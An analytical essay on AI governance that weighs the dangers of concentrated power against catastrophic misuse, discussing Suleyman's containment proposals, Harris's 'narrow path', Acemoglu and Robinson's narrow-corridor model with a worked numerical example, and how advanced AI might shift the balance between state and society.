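# AI Governance Between Concentrated Power and Catastrophic Misuse

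## The two dangers and the idea of a path between them

AI governance is the set of laws, company rules and international agreements that determine who may build and use advanced artificial intelligence, and on what terms. Many writers on the subject describe two opposite dangers. If a few people control the most capable systems, they may use them to watch and dominate everyone else. If many people have unrestrained use of those systems, someone may cause a catastrophe with them. The writers disagree about how large each danger is and whether there is a safe path between them.

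AI developers already face this difficulty when they decide whether to release a model to everyone, to a selected few or to nobody. In November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a model named GPT-6 Cyber that specialises in finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports the company's claim that researchers used it to build working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers.

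Releasing a model to everyone would let a volunteer who maintains a small software library, or a technician at a provincial hospital, search their own systems for security holes. It would also let criminals search those systems, and a criminal needs only one hole that the technician missed. Releasing it only to a selected few gives defenders time to make repairs first. OpenAI's rival Anthropic gave this reason when it offered its Claude Mythos Preview model to Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and several dozen other organisations under *Project Glasswing*. But a private company then decides who counts as a defender, and everyone it leaves out has to wait. Releasing it to nobody leaves the flaws open for whoever builds the next comparable model, while the developer alone keeps the capability. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved security customers. *OpenAI to limit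 access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) describes a mixed approach for the company's general model, GPT-6 Astra, which is released broadly, with its full power available only to a limited group of testers.

### The basic terms

Concentration means control of decisive AI capabilities by one or a few actors, whether a government, a company or a clique. Proliferation means the spread of dangerous capabilities to many actors, including some whom no threat of punishment can deter. Misuse is harm that people cause by using an AI system as they intend. A gang that breaks into a hospital's network with an AI model misuses it, and so does a police ministry that tracks dissidents with one. Both concentration and proliferation can therefore lead to misuse, although writers often reserve the word for catastrophes that small groups might cause. In misalignment, by contrast,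 an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not want.

A dual-use technology has both military and civilian applications. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, considers almost all AI dual-use. In *The AI power paradox*, Suleyman (2023) observes that the systems that drive cars can also drive tanks. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer can't recall the copies.

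The offence-defence balance describes how easy it is to do harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm. It can depend on timing as much as on the technology. A model that finds software flaws helps defence if maintainers run it months before attackers do and then install the repairs, but it helps offence if attackers run it first.

### Suleyman's dilemma and his plan for containment

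The best-known popular statement of the problem is *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by Suleyman and the writer Michael Bhaskar. They argue that a powerful generation of technology sooner or later "leads humanity toward either catastrophic or dystopian outcomes". The catastrophe they fear, such as an engineered pandemic, comes from openness. The dystopia is an authoritarian state that turns the same tools on its own population. They describe a "narrow path" between the two, and think the chances of staying on it shrink as the technology gets cheaper, more powerful and more common.

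They argue from history that foundational technologies become cheaper and easier to use, and then spread. Suleyman (2024), in *Containment for AI*, gives the example of the printing press. Europe had one in the 1440s and around 1,000 fifty years later. Nuclear weapons look like an exception, and *The Coming Wave* credits that to deliberate nonproliferation policy and the weapons' complexity and expense. Expense gives much less protection once someone has trained an AI model, because the model is a file that can be copied. Meta's Llama-1 leaked online within days of its debut in 2023.

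There is less evidence for the scale of the harm. Suleyman recalls a seminar at which a presenter showed how fast the price of DNA synthesisers was falling and concluded that a single person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". Others in the room refused to accept it. Suleyman treats their reaction as an example of what he calls the pessimism-aversion trap, the habit of looking away from frightening conclusions. He may be right, but it may also have been a reasonable response to a claim that leaves out most of the steps between owning a synthesiser and starting a pandemic. The anecdote doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

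Suleyman is more persuasive on how one danger could produce the other. In his account, a disaster, or a run of smaller ones, leads the public to demand control. Governments respond with surveillance, checks and balances weaken, and each new measure makes the next one easier to pass. Catastrophe could therefore lead a country to dystopia with plenty of popular support. He also expects power to centralise and decentralise at the same time, much as the internet gave billions of people a voice and a handful of companies enormous power. Concentration and proliferation can therefore increase together, and a society could suffer badly from both.

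The simplest way to avoid both dangers would be to stop developing the technology. Suleyman rejects this because he thinks ageing populations and strained resources make new technology necessary to preserve present living standards. He allows that some might call stagnation a third danger.

His answer is containment, which Suleyman (2025), in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*, defines as the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies" at any stage of development or deployment. He borrows the word from American policy toward the Soviet Union but wants a balance of power between people and their tools, with no rival state to hem in. The book proposes ten steps, which begin close to the technology and widen outward:

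1. Technical safety: a research programme on the scale of Apollo for AI and biological safety, with a reliable off switch as its hardest goal.
2. Audits: outside verification of what systems can do, "know your customer" checks on access to AI services, and screening of all DNA synthesis.
3. Choke points: pressure on the few suppliers of advanced chips and cloud computing, to buy time. The American export controls of October 2022 on semiconductors are his example.
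4. Makers: critics who help to build the technology instead of only commenting on it.
5. Businesses: company structures that join profit to a social purpose, which he admits is very hard to do in practice.
6. Governments: licences for the developers of the most sophisticated systems, in-house technical expertise, and a shift of taxation from labour toward capital.
7. Alliances: treaties, including with adversaries, and an international AI Audit Authority.
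8. Culture: companies that disclose their own failures, and scientists who no longer publish everything by default.
9. Movements: public pressure and citizens' assemblies.
10. Coherence: making the other nine work together.

Licences, customer checks, choke points and restraint in publishing all guard against proliferation by reducing the number of people who hold a capability, which adds to the power of governments and approved companies. Citizens' assemblies, outside audits and taxes on capital spread power more widely, but it is far from clear that their effect is as strong. An assembly can advise a ministry that licenses every advanced AI developer, but nothing in the list suggests that it could stop the ministry from abusing those licences.

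In a chapter titled "Containment must be possible", Suleyman admits that containment is not possible "in our current world". The "must" expresses a need but doesn't show that it can be met. The reviewers for Issues in Science and Technology found the policy proposals the most provocative and problematic part of *The Coming Wave*. A reviewer for the US Air Force's Air University thought that the book overstates the threat and offers containment options that Suleyman himself doubts. In his defence, he presents the measures as necessary but never as sufficient, and people sometimes have good reason to follow a plan that is unlikely to succeed. But he doesn't argue that the ten steps, even if governments carried out all of them, would leave a path between the two outcomes.

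### Harris's path between chaos and dystopia

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the American non-profit Center for Humane Technology, brought the same picture to a wider audience in a TED talk in April 2025. In *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) distinguishes what a technology makes possible from what its incentives make probable. Social media could have connected people, he says, but it produced addiction and political division because companies earned money from attention. He then asks what is probable for AI and draws two axes.

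One axis, "Let It Rip", stands for decentralised AI, with open-source models, light regulation and the newest systems available to every business, laboratory and sixteen-year-old. Harris grants that this spreads the benefits most widely, but he thinks it would probably lead to chaos, by which he means floods of deepfakes, more fraud, attacks on infrastructure and dangerous new biology. The other axis, "Lock It Down", stands for heavy regulation and a few trusted developers. He thinks this would probably lead to dystopia, with wealth and power in very few hands and surveillance everywhere. He asks his audience whom they would trust with a million times more power than anyone else.

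Harris defines the narrow path as one where "AI's power is matched with responsibility at every level". Responsibility is on neither axis, so this is less of a midpoint than the word "path" suggests, and it leaves open how many people, or which people, should hold powerful models. Two people who accept the definition could still disagree about whether OpenAI should give GPT-6 Cyber to fifty organisations or fifty thousand.

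Harris suggests restrictions on manipulative AI companions for children and product liability for developers as first steps against chaos. He suggests campaigns against pervasive surveillance and protection for whistleblowers in AI companies as first steps against dystopia. He calls the steps against chaos simple and uncontroversial, but they are small compared with the dangers he describes. Liability works on companies that a court can find and fine, so it does little about an anonymous person who downloads a model to make a weapon.

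Harris's argument in the talk depends mainly on shared understanding. He reasons that if everyone knew that everyone else found the present race insane, the rational choice would be to coordinate on another course, even before anyone knew what it was. This reasoning holds only if each competitor would rather see everybody stop than win, and can tell whether the others really have stopped. Otherwise, even rivals who see the situation clearly will keep racing. In 2023, Suleyman described the United States and China in roughly these terms, saying that each regards the other's lead as a greater risk than the technology itself. Harris assumes that the real competitors meet the conditions for coordination, but whether they do is an empirical question.

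Harris also cites precedents: the nuclear test ban, restraint on editing the human germ line, and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. He concedes that AI is much harder. Suleyman and Bhaskar explain that this is partly because past successes dealt with highly specific technologies, and no government has ever halted the spread of a general-purpose one.

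Midway through, Harris adds a caveat that could undermine the whole diagram: "But all this assumes that AI's power is controllable." He thinks it is not reliably controllable.

### Three questions inside one image

Suleyman and Harris both combine three separate questions in the image of a path: whether both dangers are real, whether any policy avoids both, and whether that policy would last.

Whether both dangers are real depends on their likelihood and scale, and popular accounts mix harms of very different sizes. Fraud and deepfakes are bad, but few people would accept a surveillance state to be rid of them. Only harms on the scale of a pandemic could begin to justify one, so evidence about the extreme cases matters most. If one danger turned out to be far smaller than the other, a government could focus on avoiding the larger one, and the path between them would not be narrow.

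It is also possible that both dangers are real and no policy avoids both. If stopping every person who would release a pathogen requires watching everyone, then even the least surveillance that prevents catastrophe is enough to enable tyranny. A path between the dangers is more likely to exist if some measures reduce one without adding to the other. Software patches and vaccines seem to be candidates, because they weaken attacks without requiring control over the attackers.

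A policy that avoids both dangers this year might still fail later. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that humanity must walk the narrow path forever and that one misstep is enough to fall. If the chance of falling is a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of staying on the path for a century is about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 0.1 per cent a year, it is about 90 per cent. Given unlimited time, any constant risk, however small, ends in a fall. A middle course can last only if the yearly risk keeps shrinking or if people can recover from a misstep.

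The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson hold that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor where neither state nor society overpowers the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if some level of technology made the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, only much stronger policing or global governance could prevent it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to speed up protective technologies that need no central authority, a programme he calls d/acc. Glen Weyl, an economist, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, promote Plurality, a programme to develop technology that helps people cooperate across social differences. Researchers who worry about misaligned AI object that all these positions assume people, whether few or many, will remain in control of the technology.

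## Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of how liberty survives

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson try to explain why some societies have both order and liberty when so many have lacked one or the other. The book is about states and citizens, with cases from imperial China to the Pacific colonies. The two dangers it describes, an unrestrained government and the absence of an effective one, are broader than the concentration and proliferation of AI capabilities.

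*Democracy on a knife-edge* (2019), a review in Stabroek News, opens with a joke that sums up the thesis. A visitor to a refugee camp complains to a shopkeeper that the government at home is the biggest thief. The shopkeeper thanks God that his people don't have that problem, since they only steal from each other.

### Absent, despotic and shackled

Acemoglu and Robinson take the word Leviathan from Thomas Hobbes, who used it for a state powerful enough to keep the peace. An Absent Leviathan is too weak to do so. A Despotic Leviathan keeps order, but society cannot restrain it. A Shackled Leviathan can enforce the law, and its citizens are organised well enough to make it obey the law too. In *Commissioned Book Review*, Hajnal (2023) summarises John Locke's understanding of liberty as the freedom to order one's actions and possessions independently of the will of others. Violent neighbours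 and kings can both take this freedom away, so only the Shackled Leviathan protects it.

Without an effective state, people can still keep order through customs that settle disputes and hold back the ambitious, but these customs can confine them as tightly as a government would. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the "cage of norms". Before 1852, Montenegro's ruling bishop could not coerce its clans, and blood feuds largely took the place of courts. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017) quotes the country's first attempt at a written law, from 1796. A man who struck another owed him fifty sequins, but a victim who killed his attacker on the spot went unpunished. The politician Milovan Djilas wrote that such feuds had killed his father, an uncle and both his grandfathers. Norms can also stop a state from forming. *Political Economy of State Building*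 (Acemoglu, 2015) gives the example of the Tiv of Nigeria, whose precolonial institutions made it hard for anyone to accumulate power.

According to the Liberal Currents review *A Fraught and Narrow Corridor for Liberty*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a Leviathan stays shackled because citizens are ready to protest against abuses and can hold officials to account through bodies such as legislatures. Constitutions and elections don't explain how it stays shackled, because they are part of what being shackled means.

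They call the resulting competition the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place. If either the state or society falls behind, the country leaves the corridor. As the state takes on new tasks, it becomes more capable. Citizens organise to control it, and their demands give it further tasks. For example, the historian Charles Tilly found that as the British state's revenue and personnel grew between 1758 and 1833, popular protest changed from local quarrels into national campaigns run by associations.

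### Switzerland and Prussia

Switzerland entered the corridor and stayed there. In 1291 men from three mountain cantons swore an oath to help each other and settle their disputes under a common charter. They refused to accept any judge who had bought his office or came from outside the valleys, which undercut the authority of the Habsburg dukes. The cantons had their own assemblies, and in 1315 their combined army defeated the Habsburgs at Morgarten. From 1415 delegates of all the cantons met regularly. A common state therefore grew out of agreements among communities that could already resist a state.

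Prussia began with similar institutions but, on Acemoglu and Robinson's account, left the corridor or its edge. Its Hohenzollern rulers had to negotiate taxes with representative bodies called Estates. The Thirty Years War devastated their lands, and Frederick William, who came to power in 1640, wanted a much stronger army. In 1653 he obtained 530,000 thalers over six years and the right to collect the money himself, in exchange for exempting the nobility from tax. He used the revenue to start a bureaucracy, then taxed without consent and had leading opponents arrested or intimidated. By 1659 the Estates dealt only with local matters.

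Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) tell these histories in detail in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* and argue that the two countries differed only modestly around 1600. The Hohenzollerns had somewhat more control over their territory than the Habsburgs had over the Swiss. Their model is meant to show how such a small difference could lead to such different states.

### The contest between state and society

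The model has two players: an elite that controls the state, and society, which is everyone else. The state's capacity, *s*, is its ability to tax, run courts and carry out decisions across its territory. Society's capacity, *x*, is people's ability to organise and act together. Both run from 0 to 1.

The players compete for the country's whole output, which the simplest version fixes at 1. The elite wins if

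*s* ≥ *x* + *σ*

where *σ* is a random number that stands for luck. If *H* is the probability distribution of *σ*, the elite wins with probability *H*(*s* − *x*) and society with probability *H*(*x* − *s*). The contest may be a strike, an election or a civil war. It need not take place at all, since two sides that know the odds can divide the output accordingly.

Each side chooses how much to invest in its own capacity, which wears away at a constant rate *δ* without upkeep. Investing faster takes more resources. A side whose capacity is below a threshold, *γ*, needs extra resources, because it is hard to build from almost nothing. For example, a government has to train and post its tax collectors before it can collect much, and a protest movement needs an organisation before it can call a national strike.

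A little more capacity raises a side's chance of winning by *h*(*s* − *x*), where *h* is the density of *σ*. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that *h* is highest at zero and falls away equally in both directions. Extra strength is therefore worth most in a close contest, and it is worth the same to both sides. Each side invests until

*h*(*s* − *x*) = marginal cost of investing + any extra cost below the threshold

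This is why a side that falls far behind gives up. A village militia facing a national army gains almost nothing from ten more rifles, because it will very probably lose anyway. The army has little reason to raise another regiment either. Economists call this the discouragement effect, and Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied it in races in the 1980s. Below the threshold, the extra cost makes the decline faster.

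The country can then settle into one of three steady states, in which neither side's capacity changes any further. In the inclusive steady state, which corresponds to the Shackled Leviathan, both capacities reach 1. In the despotic steady state, society's capacity is 0 and the state's is between its threshold and 1. In the weak steady state, the Absent Leviathan, the state's capacity is 0 and society's is moderate.

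### Three starting points

The numbers here are an illustration and describe no real country. They use the parameter values that Acemoglu and Robinson chose for a simulation in 2017, with thresholds of 0.35 for society and 0.40 for the state, and wear of 0.1 per unit of time:

- *h*(*z*) = (1 + cos π*z*) / 2
- change in *x* = max{(*h* − max{0.35 − *x*, 0}) / 6.5, 0} − 0.1
- change in *s* = max{(*h* − max{0.40 − *s*, 0}) / 6, 0} − 0.1

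In a country where society's strength starts at 0.2 and the state's at 0.7, the gap is 0.5, so *h* is 0.5. Society is 0.15 below its threshold, and subtracting this from *h* leaves a net incentive of 0.35. Dividing by 6.5 gives investment of about 0.054. Wear removes 0.1, so society weakens by about 0.046 per unit of time. The state weakens too, but more slowly, and the gap widens until society's strength reaches zero.

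| Start (society, state) | Value of extra strength, *h* | Society's initial change | State's initial change | Where the country settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | +0.054 | +0.067 | (1, 1), inclusive |
| (0.2, 0.7) | 0.50 | −0.046 | −0.017 | (0, 0.44), despotic |
| (0.7, 0.2) | 0.50 | −0.023 | −0.050 | (0.40, 0), weak |

The state that wins outright falls from 0.7 to 0.44, because it has nobody left to compete with. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude from this that a state becomes most capable when society can resist it. Political scientists such as Samuel Huntington, by contrast, had argued that a strong ruler must build the state first and that democracy can come later.

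In the example, a war can be modeled as a sudden gain of 0.3 in the state's capacity. A country at (0.9, 0) moves to (0.9, 0.3) and slides back to a weak state, since society is still too far ahead. A country at (0.7, 0.2) moves to (0.7, 0.5), and from there both sides grow until they reach the inclusive state. A country at (0.3, 0.5) would have become inclusive in peacetime, but the war moves it to (0.3, 0.8) and it becomes despotic. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret Montenegro, Switzerland and Prussia in this way. All three faced war, and its effect depended on how strong state and society already were.

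### What widens and narrows the corridor

The corridor is the set of starting points from which a country reaches the inclusive state. Its width depends first on how hard it is for each side to keep up. In the example, once both sides are above their thresholds, society grows only while the gap between them is less than about 0.40. If society's cost coefficient rises from 3.25 to 4, the limit falls to about 0.30. Anything that makes it harder for citizens to organise therefore narrows the corridor. Advanced AI could make organising harder or easier.

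The inclusive state also depends on the stakes. If the prize is worth 0.6 instead of 1, extra strength is worth at most 0.6, even when the two sides are equally matched. That is less than the 0.65 society must give up at the margin to maintain its strength, so the inclusive state disappears.

More strength on one side can also be harmful, even if it raises output. In their *Online Appendix*, Acemoglu and Robinson let output rise with society's capacity and find that the corridor's boundaries shift. A country that was inside the corridor can end up with a weak state, because society has become too strong for the elite to keep up.

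The corridor may be missing where state and society are both weak. Many countries have moved directly between weak and despotic government, which the basic model rules out because the corridor always lies between them. In a modified version, the extra cost of building capacity from a low level depends on relative strength, so the side that is slightly ahead has the advantage. Near the point where both capacities are zero, any small gap grows, and the country becomes either weak or despotic. In this version, a poor and disorganised society can't enter the corridor simply by matching the strength of its weak state, because both have to become stronger first.

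The corridor is widest when people are patient. If both sides care enough about the future, the inclusive state is the only stable outcome, because a side at zero would make the investment needed to recover once and then benefit for a long time. Acemoglu and Robinson think impatience is realistic, because ruling families die out and wars destroy states. But their numerical example needs a great deal of impatience. Its dynamics match those of the short-sighted model when the discount rate is above 100 per unit of time, which means that players ignore almost everything more than a few hundredths of a unit ahead. By comparison, a side at full strength that invested nothing would take ten units to decline to zero. The example isn't fitted to any country, so it doesn't refute the theory, but despotic and weak traps seem to depend heavily on short-sightedness.

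### Why liberty can still fail

In the model, the inclusive state is stable, and a country that strays a little returns to it. This makes the corridor safer than the knife-edge it is often described as. Suppose state and society both have a capacity of 1 and a crisis reduces society's to 0.7. The contest is still close enough for society to rebuild. If the crisis reduces it to 0.5, building strength is no longer worth the effort, so society declines further and the country becomes despotic without another shock.

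Liberty therefore depends on continuous effort. Capacity wears away, so citizens who stop organising become weaker even if nobody attacks them, and a state that stops building its capacity gives them less reason to organise. Changing costs can also narrow the corridor, even if a country has done nothing wrong. The publisher's summary of the book describes the corridor as "becoming narrower and more treacherous" today. The theory offers a reason why a middle course for AI could last with a low yearly risk of failure, which is that small mistakes correct themselves as long as both sides can still compete. This self-correction does not protect against a large shock.

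### Objections and replies

Dixit (2021), in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, admires the historical sweep of the book but wants the categories of state and society broken down further. In Prussia, for example, the nobles in the Estates were part of society when they bargained with Frederick William, because Acemoglu and Robinson allow society to include local elites. The nobles then accepted a tax exemption and let him collect taxes from everyone else. It is hard to tell how much of society's capacity was lost in this bargain and how much passed to the state. Acemoglu and Robinson can reply that every model simplifies, and that their main result survives other ways of modelling the contest. That is a good defence of the mechanism, but it doesn't help readers decide which groups to count as state and which as society.

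Acemoglu and Robinson compare states by tax revenue as a share of national income, and estimate about 10 per cent for Switzerland in 1860 against 5 per cent for Prussia. This would support the claim that inclusive states become the most capable. But the recorded Swiss figure, 1.8 per cent, covers only the central government. They found no historical estimates for the cantons, so they inferred the rest from how much larger local taxes were than federal ones in 1965 and 2018. They may well be right, since the cantons taxed income long before the federal government did. Still, one comparison that relies on data from more than a century later is thin evidence for a general law. They also offer no comparable number for society's capacity.

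Surdea Hernea (2021), in *Book review*, objects that the book treats the struggle between state and society as the explanation without specifying a causal relationship. If a country became despotic, one can always say afterwards that its state must have been too strong. The papers answer part of this objection by specifying the mechanism and making two predictions that could turn out false. The most capable states should emerge from a balance between state and society, and the longer a country has been despotic, the harder it should find the move to an inclusive state. Acemoglu and Robinson apply the second prediction to China, which they do not expect to move smoothly to democracy as it modernises.

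The objection still has some force for individual cases. The boundaries of the corridor have no exact formula, and nobody has measured where a country stood in 1600. Acemoglu and Robinson write only that it is "plausible to believe" that Prussia was in or near the corridor before the war. They also changed the cost function to allow direct moves between weak and despotic states. Revising a model to fit the facts is reasonable, but the model then can't be credited with predicting those facts.

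The economist Deirdre McCloskey complains that the theory is mechanical, confuses necessary with sufficient conditions and neglects ideas, above all liberalism. Acemoglu and Robinson do count moral commitments and political culture as sources of society's capacity, citing research on the civil war in El Salvador. I think the more serious gap is that ideas enter the model only by changing the amount of this capacity, *x*. A mass movement that wants fair courts would add as much to *x* as one that wants a dictator, although they would have opposite effects on liberty.

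Libertarian reviewers object to the growth of the state itself. A reviewer for the libertarian Cato Institute titles his review after a shackled Leviathan that keeps growing, and in the model the inclusive state does end at maximum capacity. A reviewer for the Independent Institute adds that Acemoglu and Robinson equate statelessness with lawlessness too easily, when stateless communities often govern themselves well compared with their real alternatives. The simplest version of the model supports these critics, because in the worked example society wins about 85 per cent of contests under a weak state and only half under an inclusive one. Citizens gain from the corridor only if capable states and organised societies also produce more, which the appendix assumes. Acemoglu and Robinson have a better reply in the cage of norms, since a clan that wins against the state may still dominate its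 own members, which the equations leave out. The Cato reviewer grants that the cage is among the most serious arguments against anarchy.

The theory has the most trouble with relations between states. Charles Tilly wrote that "War made the state, and the state made war", and a survey of theories of the state by the political scientist Yuhua Wang identifies a branch of research that focuses on competition between states. Acemoglu and Robinson answer Tilly well by explaining why war strengthened the Swiss confederation, helped to make Prussia despotic and left Montenegro without a state. But their model treats war only as an outside shock. Foreign governments are not players in it, so it can't show how they respond when a rival becomes stronger, or how two countries might push each other out of the corridor through an arms race. Even a country whose state and society are perfectly balanced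 can lose its liberty to an invader.

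## What advanced AI does to the balance between state and society

A new technology, like a war, can shift the balance between a state and its citizens. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that matches the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They argue that AGI could push a free society out of the corridor on either side. Governments could use it to watch and control citizens far more closely, which would move society towards the Despotic Leviathan. If companies, campaigners and criminals adopt it faster than governments do, the state could lose the ability to govern, and society would move towards the Absent Leviathan.

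Advanced AI may affect the balance between state and society by changing officials' individual decisions, the structure of agencies and the ways voters influence government. A tax authority is a useful example, because a state that can't collect taxes can do little else.

### A tax authority run by AI

The US Internal Revenue Service already uses software to open and process audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules. Bullock and colleagues partly attribute the high audit rate among claimants, which falls heavily on Black single mothers, to this software. A more capable system could recognise trivial discrepancies and drop those cases, and could also work through the complicated returns of the rich.

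The same system could remove the leniency that makes many laws tolerable. In 2022 the American road-safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as it had learned to do from human drivers. A tax authority that can check every receipt could be just as strict about every small mistake. Bullock and colleagues count it as an advantage that strict enforcement exposes badly written laws, but taxpayers would live under those laws until the legislature changed them. Taxpayers would also find it harder to hold anyone responsible, because nobody can punish an AI system as they would an official. If several agencies use the same model, they all make the same error.

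Better software does not automatically make an agency more powerful. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation in which a model flagged firms as fraudulent and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

AGI could also change who makes decisions inside the agency. In a system-level bureaucracy, software makes routine decisions and few officials use their own judgement. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to spread this arrangement to work that now requires judgement. Organisations do best when they keep knowledge and decisions in the same place, a principle the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) set out for firms and markets in a talk on transformative AI. A local tax inspector decides cases partly because she knows things about local businesses that head office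 doesn't. If head office can collect and process everything she knows, it has less reason to leave the decision to her.

An order to audit the government's critics now needs the cooperation of many officials, which protects liberty because any of them can refuse or tell a journalist. If one AI system carries out all audits, the order may need only the few people who instruct the system. Bullock and colleagues warn that AGI will centralise control in this way unless governments deliberately create ways for others to share it. The danger exists even if the system does exactly what its operators want.

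Voters are supposed to correct a government agency by electing the legislature that sets its budget and rules, and by commenting on its practices. Bullock and colleagues consider adding "digital twins", AI models that imitate individual citizens' preferences and could vote on their behalf. They suggest that a twin that represents someone correctly in 99 per cent of cases would be a reasonable proxy when that person lacks time or knowledge.

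Whether 99 per cent is good enough depends on whether the errors favour one side. Suppose that 50.4 per cent of citizens oppose a tax rise and 49.6 per cent support it. If the twins misrepresent 1 per cent of citizens, all of them opponents, the rise passes with 50.6 per cent. Whoever builds the twins could produce such an error on purpose. If the government builds them, the state that collects the tax also measures the public's consent to it. Bullock and colleagues raise similar worries about manipulation and accuracy, and ask whether people who delegate their vote lose some of their dignity. Researchers are still far from building such twins. One study they cite built its twins from little more than demographic details and choices between pairs of policies.

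### Legibility

The political scientist James C. Scott popularised the word legibility for a state's ability to see and measure what it governs. Birth registers and company accounts make people and businesses legible. A tax authority can see the wages an employer reports, but it can't see most of what a trader earns in cash.

Samuel Hammond, one of the paper's three authors, had already written about legibility in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays published by the Foundation for American Innovation. He cites a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso of the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. The bureaucracy grew as railways and telegraph lines, which reached different places at different times, let politicians monitor distant officials. AI could reduce the cost of monitoring again, for instance by continuously analysing camera footage that the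 police now look at only after someone reports a crime.

Citizens can also use AI to hide from the state. It could help them design complex financial structures or invent identities, and billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more activity than any agency can follow. Bullock and colleagues call the result a "legibility arms race". They cite digital payments, which have helped suppress the black market in countries such as India, and cryptocurrencies, which have given money launderers new options.

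Advanced AI could strengthen the state against some people and weaken it against others, and a single measure of the balance between state and society would not show this difference. A tax authority, for example, could be overbearing towards an employee, who has few ways to hide her income, and almost absent for a wealthy investor, who has many with the help of an AI accountant. The audits of low-paid workers suggest that this has already begun.

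Bullock and colleagues want the state to see only what it needs to govern. If a tax authority used their remedies, privacy-preserving technology might let a claimant prove that her income is below the limit without handing over her bank statements. The software assessing her claim would give reasons that an auditor could check, and a human official would remain responsible for the decision. Elected representatives would oversee the AI agents, and one district would try the arrangement before the whole country adopted it. For companies, Bullock and colleagues recommend updating antitrust law.

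The human official is the weakest part of this plan. If she approves 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to decide whether she disagrees. The plan also depends on the government reforming itself before the pressure arrives.

### If governments adapt too slowly

In the third essay of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond imagines an American government that barely changes. As income moves from wages to capital and AI accountants complicate everyone's affairs, the share of tax returns the IRS audits collapses in the early 2030s. AI-assisted lawsuits flood the courts, so businesses take their disputes to private AI arbitrators. Consumers trust private platforms more than government inspectors. Neighbourhoods then run their own surveillance networks, and after 2040 many cities become company towns, with checkpoints and sensors that test waste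 water for engineered pathogens. Governments fragment or keep only a few core tasks.

Hammond expects liberal states to weaken relative to the rest of society, partly because of constitutional limits on government. The Fifth Amendment protects Americans from having to incriminate themselves, so the police could not simply make a suspect take a highly reliable AI lie-detector test. An employer could secretly record a worker and analyse the worker's face. American law restricts lie-detector tests at work, but Hammond thinks nobody could enforce it against a method so easy to conceal. The most invasive monitoring would therefore move into private hands. Companies also adopt AI faster than governments do.

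Hammond calls the scenario informed speculation. His best evidence is ride-hailing. In New York, taxis fell from about 90 per cent of trips to about 10 per cent in five years, and competing apps took over much of the taxi commission's regulatory role. But this is a single market where customers disliked the old service, and a taxi licence is much easier to replace than the power to tax or imprison.

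He also sees advantages in private provision, because competition and contracts restrain companies and unhappy customers can leave. That works for a comedy club that confiscates phones, but leaving a town whose owner controls the housing, the police and the courts is much harder. Residents of such a town may have less liberty than before, even though the state has formally retreated.

### Acemoglu's own view of AI

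Acemoglu is more worried about the companies that build AI and about what they build. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson conclude that "the current path of AI is neither good for the economy nor for democracy" (quoted in GeekWire's *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy*), but they think society can choose another path.

In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler, Acemoglu explains the choice between automating work and creating new tasks for people. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines and reduces labour's share of income. He credits technologies that create new tasks with much of the growth in American wages after the Second World War. Japanese and South Korean carmakers redesigned jobs to create new tasks when they brought in robots, but American companies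 did this much less. He wants "pro-worker AI", which would help a nurse or an electrician do things they could not do before.

Acemoglu connects this to liberty through shared prosperity, which he regards as the main promise that held liberal democracies together. In *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, he told Lichtenberg (2026) that liberal democracy could not survive if 50 to 70 per cent of people lost their jobs and their hope. He does not predict that this will happen. In the same interview he said that there is little evidence of wide adoption outside coding and that employment in customer service has barely changed. In an earlier essay, *Harms of AI*, he also conceded that there was no conclusive evidence that the harms were imminent or substantial.

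Cowen challenged Acemoglu on whether AI concentrates power at all, given that open models are perhaps nine months behind the best proprietary ones. Acemoglu said he goes back and forth. He put the chance that the developers of large models will not capture most of the gains at roughly 30 per cent, a number he said he was making up. He takes the companies' valuations and the rivalry between the United States and China as signs that the winner will take all. Valuations reflect investors' expectations, though, which can be wrong. Acemoglu would prefer smaller models trained on high-quality data for particular fields, which he thinks would spread power more widely.

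Hammond fears that society will outrun the state, and his main remedy is for government to adopt AI and reform itself. Acemoglu fears that ordinary citizens will lose economic power. He recommends limits on the largest technology companies, a stronger voice for workers, and a review of how governments tax wages and capital, but he doesn't want a regulator that approves only pro-worker systems. Bullock and colleagues partly connect the two concerns by citing research that industrial employment strengthened democracy because it made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Workers would lose the leverage of a strike if their labor were no longer needed.

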